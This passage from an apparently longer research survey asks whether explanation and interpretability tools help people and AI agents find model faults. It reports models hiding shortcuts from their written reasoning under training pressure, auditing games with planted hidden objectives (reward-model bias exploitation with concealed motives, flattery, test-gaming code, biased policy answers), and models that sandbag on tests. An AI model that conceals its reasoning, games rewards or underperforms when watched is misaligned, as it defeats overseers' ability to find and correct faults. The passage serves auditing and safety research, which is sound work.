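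If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The penalty would then have increased the unmentioned ones from about 11 to 46 and reduced the openly mentioned ones only from about 89 to 80.

In a comparable run where the penalty was assigned without access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. This suggests that exposing the reasoning to the penalty caused the drop in the other run, although both the run and the comparison were limited.

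Leaving the reasoning alone in training may not be enough. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro still scores higher than all current models on CoTControl, which measures how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. A model with that ability could leave something out of its reasoning without being trained to.

Written reasoning is better evidence of a fault than of its absence. If a model's written reasoning includes a plan to take a shortcut, and the model then takes it, a developer has found something worth fixing. The developer learns much less from reasoning that shows no sign of a fault, especially if training put pressure on the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless.

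### Choices spread over many steps

Token-level methods work best when a single token sends an answer wrong, but agents often fail in other ways. For example, an agent planning a trip might round down each of twenty prices a little, so that the total comes out just within the user's budget when it is really well over. Correcting any one price would not fix the plan. Tan and colleagues' procedure would exclude this failure because it requires a single wrong token with an alternative that leads to a correct result. That may be one reason why only 17% of the agent failures gave a clean pair, though the weakness of the model is another.

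A developer can also explain a longer stretch of text by scoring the prompt's contribution to all of its tokens together, because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Nguyen specifies that such an explanation should hold the original answer fixed. The explanation then shows how the prompt supported the text the model wrote, but not how an early choice ruled out other answers.

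To compare the text with an alternative, a developer has to choose that alternative from an enormous number of possible texts. With ten plausible tokens at each of twenty steps, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences. Once two sequences differ, the model produces every later token from a different context, so the developer is no longer comparing two options at the same point.

Agents are harder still to explain because their surroundings respond to what they do. If an agent had opened another file, it would have read something else and might have taken different steps afterwards. No attribution method can calculate this from the recorded run. A developer can change one step and run the agent again. Nguyen suggests a similar test for a model that repeatedly refines its whole text, which is to disturb one stage and then run the model to the end. Rerunning the agent can show that the step mattered,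 but not why the model chose it. It can also miss steps that duplicate each other, for the same reason that occlusion misses redundant features.

Tan and colleagues propose scoring whole phrases or reasoning steps instead of tokens, but leave this to future work. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a step and what the agent should have done instead.

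## Whether explanations help people find faults

A developer who asks why a model went wrong usually wants to repair it. Researchers test whether explanations help with that by giving people a model and a task and measuring how well they do. More recently, researchers have also given such tasks to AI agents, because an agent can repeat an investigation many times.

### How data scientists used the tools

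Kaur and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197 to see how they used two tools to find common problems in models. One tool was SHAP, and the other built additive models. Participants trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. An additive model's curves match the model exactly, so people can misread an explanation even when it is perfectly faithful.

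Later research supports this result. Kaur and colleagues (2024) report that several studies of practitioners and lay users found that people misused and over-trusted such tools, and that the extra information did not enable them to judge a model or its data accurately. But evidence from people who misread a tool doesn't show whether it would help someone who understood it.

### Predicting what a model will do

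Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested 32 trained undergraduates, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The basic test had four steps:

1. Participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations.
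2. They predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the same new inputs a second time.

In another version, participants saw the model's output for an input, then had to predict its output for a changed version of that input. The researchers balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so participants could not do well just by giving the true answer.

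The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw the explanations. The film and income columns split about 2,100 responses by dataset, and the other two split the same responses by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | New inputs | Changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting accuracy) | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
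| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Comparison with a typical case | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Steps to a counterfactual | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four together | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes were statistically significant: LIME on income records and typical cases on changed inputs. If no method had any effect, we would still expect about one significant result by chance. But the margins of error were between 8 and 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. It also had no group that repeated the test without explanations, so practice may account for part of any gain.

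The counterfactual method showed participants which edits would reverse the model's decision. This made them only 2.5 points better at predicting the effect of other edits, with a margin of error of almost 12.

Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped. They rated the combination of all four among the best, yet it produced no clear improvement. This is a reason to be careful with surveys in which practitioners say explanations helped them.

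### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

Predicting a model's outputs is only indirectly related to debugging it. In 2020, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested debugging directly and found that some explanations could reveal a model's reliance on a *spurious signal*, a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real connection to it. However, the researchers knew the signal in advance. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines cases where the user does not know the signal. It describes an engineer who receives a model for diagnosing arthritis from knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image.

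Their user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants had to decide whether to recommend models that recognised dog breeds. Some models were sound and others relied on a spurious signal. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group, but not the other, about possible spurious signals.

Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or none. SmoothGrad produced heat maps. TCAV measured how much a class depended on a predefined concept, such as stripes. Influence functions ranked training images by their effect on a prediction. The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

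| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods was effective without a warning. Even without one, though, people who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the faulty model a median rating one point below the sound model's, while people without explanations gave both models the same median rating. The explanations seem to have made participants less confident in the faulty model, but not enough to reject it.

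The heat maps also gave false alarms. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlighted only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. For dog breeds, plain gradient maps averaged 0.71 when the model relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted would have learned almost nothing about whether the model used it. Blurred backgrounds were harder still to detect with these methods, even when the researchers knew about them.

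*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown spurious correlations. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation on this task. But its score compares explanations of a faulty model with those of a sound one, and the engineer has no sound model to use for comparison.

Explanations have since exposed at least one unknown signal in practice, the question marks in Google DeepMind's data on harmful requests. Smith and colleagues count this as a success for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), though they think they could plausibly have found the problem without SAEs, given more time. They were experts examining their own data, so the case does not contradict the results for ordinary users.

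### Studies of non-experts in 2026

People without technical training now use language models to check facts, and they too need to notice when a system is wrong. Warren, Sun and colleagues (*Show me the evidence*, 2026) asked non-experts to judge whether claims were true and whether an AI system's verdicts on them were right. The researchers varied the type of explanation, how certain the system was, and whether its advice was correct. Participants could look at the evidence behind each verdict.

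Participants relied on the evidence in every condition, but looked at it less often when they had an explanation in ordinary language. They turned to the evidence when an explanation seemed insufficient or flawed, which doesn't protect people from a wrong explanation that sounds convincing.

The study is part of Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), which also covers highlighted words and written reasoning. Sun argues that no single form of explanation suits every task, and that researchers should measure usefulness separately from faithfulness and plausibility. In the fact-checking study, participants needed the evidence to check the explanation.

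*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) gave non-experts a tool for experimenting on a language model's internals. One of its techniques is *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. For example, copying the right activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into the same sentence about the Colosseum is enough to change the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

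The researchers randomly assigned 32 people to PatchLens and 29 to Transformer Explainer, a tool that teaches how transformers are built. Afterwards, PatchLens users correctly answered an average of 7.44 out of 13 questions about language models, and Transformer Explainer users answered 8.66. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more. The study could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 answers or more, so it does not show that the tools teach equally well.

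PatchLens users experimented more. Twenty-one of them wrote at least one prompt from scratch, compared with one person in the other group. They also found the work less mentally demanding. But they answered a smaller share of the questions correctly than the other group did, while rating their own understanding about as highly (3.45 against 3.30 out of 5).

Participants also rated their confidence in explaining why a model gave one response "rather than a different one". Confidence rose for more PatchLens users than for other participants, but the difference was uncertain. The researchers did not test whether participants could explain such a response, or require them to find a fault. In an earlier workshop by the same team, most of the philosophy students who finished found potentially interesting behaviour, but they struggled to design experiments to test whether it was general.

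### Searching for a planted fault

Audits of language models are closer to a developer's real task. In an *auditing game*, researchers train a model to have a hidden fault, then ask people who do not know what the fault is to find it. Sam Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025, and three of the four teams found the model's hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

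The model's objective was to get high scores from *reward models*, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. The researchers invented an academic paper describing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, and trained the model on documents about this paper. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why it did so.

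One auditing method in this study was to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, which could reveal information it had learned to hide. Interpretability tools could also help auditors succeed, but Anthropic says they did so by helping auditors trace the strange behaviour to the training data. Marks later acknowledged that ordinary semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good alternative for this. He took that as evidence that training data is easier to understand without interpretability tools than he had realised. The three successes therefore show that people can find a hidden objective, but they are weak evidence that people need explanations of a model's internals to do so.

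Human teams are scarce and cannot repeat a test once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent to compare tools on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 faults, such as flattering users, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers trained each fault into models using either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, and used two methods to train the models not to admit the fault.

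The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second language model write varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. The improvement came from trying many different inputs, since the same three techniques did no better than chat without the second model to generate prompts.

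Tools that used the model's internals did less well. On the models easiest to audit, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained more strongly not to confess, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. One tool, which steered models towards honesty, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%, partly because the steered models admitted to faults they did not have.

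Sometimes a tool found the right evidence but the agent failed to use it. One model secretly wrote programs that produced the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. An SAE found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. In another case, an SAE helped the agent discover a model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs, while the agent found it in only 1 of 16 with chat alone. With each of two prompting tools, it found the bias in 15 of 16.

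Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that as agents become more capable, they may get better at using good tools to investigate successfully. Their results come from one fairly weak agent, and a human expert might have recognised what the contest features meant.

### Agents with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported a better result for natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary text. They returned to the model with the fictional paper and used a stronger investigator agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6. To succeed, the agent had to find the root cause, which was that the model had learned about known biases in reward models and was exploiting them.

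Anthropic reports that agents without access to the training data won between 12% and 15% of the time when they had an NLA, and less than 3% of the time when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs found features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that linked them. In a typical win, the agent provoked one of the odd habits, read the NLA's descriptions of the activations, and found a reference to known reward-model biases.

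An agent without data access still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also chose the network layer using earlier work on the same model. Explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models, and someone investigating an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to choose. The researchers had also changed the grading rules to give more credit to evidence from a model's internals, which they thought the old rules undervalued. They calibrated the new grader against their own judgements of 22 reports.

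The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* (2026) reports that NLA descriptions were accurate about 64% of the time on general themes, but only 24% of the time on specific quotations or numbers. An agent can test what a description suggests by talking to the model, so these errors do less damage than they would in a final report.

NLAs did not help agents that could search the documents used in the model's initial training. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional paper almost immediately. Agents that were also given the later training data were less successful, because they assumed that the fault came from later training and spent most of their time searching that data. NLAs did help these agents.

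### Why a planted fault may be easier to find

All of these audits used faults that researchers had put there on purpose. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that such faults can leave unusually strong traces. Fine-tuning is narrow when all the examples concern one subject. The researchers compared 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the originals by calculating

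δⱼ = average over texts of (hⱼ after fine-tuning − hⱼ before)

where hⱼ is the list of activations at token j. They used the first five tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning affected the model only when its subject came up, the average difference should reveal little about that subject.

The difference often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, it corresponded to words such as "culinary", and adding it to the model's activations made the model reply to unrelated prompts with recipes. An AI agent that had this information and was allowed to send five prompts identified the broad subject for 91% of the models. The best agent without the information identified it for 39%, even with 50 prompts.

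The researchers think this is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by representing cakes all the time, even before the text mentions them. When they removed the difference from the activations, the three models they tested got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them got better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing ordinary text into the training data reduced the traces substantially, even with one ordinary example for every ten about the subject. In one model, this also weakened the false beliefs the training was meant to create. Broad training, such as teaching a model to chat, left few traces or none. A fault that arises naturally from a small part of a varied dataset may therefore be much harder to find this way.

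The results from AuditBench fit this explanation. Models that learned a fault from documents about it were easier to audit than models that learned it from example conversations, half of which were ordinary. The two training methods also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive. Investigators in an auditing game also know that there is a fault to find, while a developer checking a new model may be looking for a fault that doesn't exist.

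Planted faults are harder to find in one respect, because the researchers trained these models to hide them, whereas a self-driving car that ignores fire engines does not conceal it. NLAs have also helped people find the causes of natural faults, as in the case of the Russian answers. That case had no comparison group, so we don't know whether an investigator with another tool would have found the faulty training examples just as quickly.

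### Explanations compared with more testing

The simplest alternative to an explanation is to run the model on more inputs, which is usually the better method once someone suspects a particular cause. Adebayo and colleagues established which of their models were faulty by adding the suspect signal to images. They called a model faulty if its prediction changed to the class associated with the signal more than 85% of the time, and sound if this happened less than 10% of the time. The test separated models that could hardly be told apart using gradient maps.

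Testing is harder when nobody knows what to look for. If a fault affects a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests will include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault affects one input in a thousand, 3,000 random tests have a 95% chance of triggering it at least once. A fault that affects one input in a million takes about three million tests to reach the same chance. Someone also has to recognise the failure when it appears, and the test inputs have to resemble the ones that matter. For example, if a driving system fails only when it meets a parked fire engine, running more tests without parked fire engines will not reveal the fault.

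The choice of inputs can matter more than their number. One of the AuditBench models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and none of the tools that used the model's internals helped. When a tool had the model write messages as if it were the user, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the fault in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

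Testing can fail completely if a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 auditing game in which investigators who could only prompt the models could not identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests. Testing also finds behaviours more readily than their causes. In the NLA experiment, agents with NLAs did not find significantly more of the model's odd habits than agents without NLAs, but they were better at finding what connected those habits. A developer needs to know that connection to decide what to change in the training data.

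Marks argues that interpretability will be most valuable where developers cannot create data that separates a good mechanism from a bad one. For example, a model might answer with what it has learned is true, or with what it predicts the user believes. Both produce the same answers when the user is right, so testing the model on more questions of this kind would not distinguish them. Another participant in the same discussion doubted that this would be a problem in practice if developers put as much effort into creating suitable data as into interpretability.
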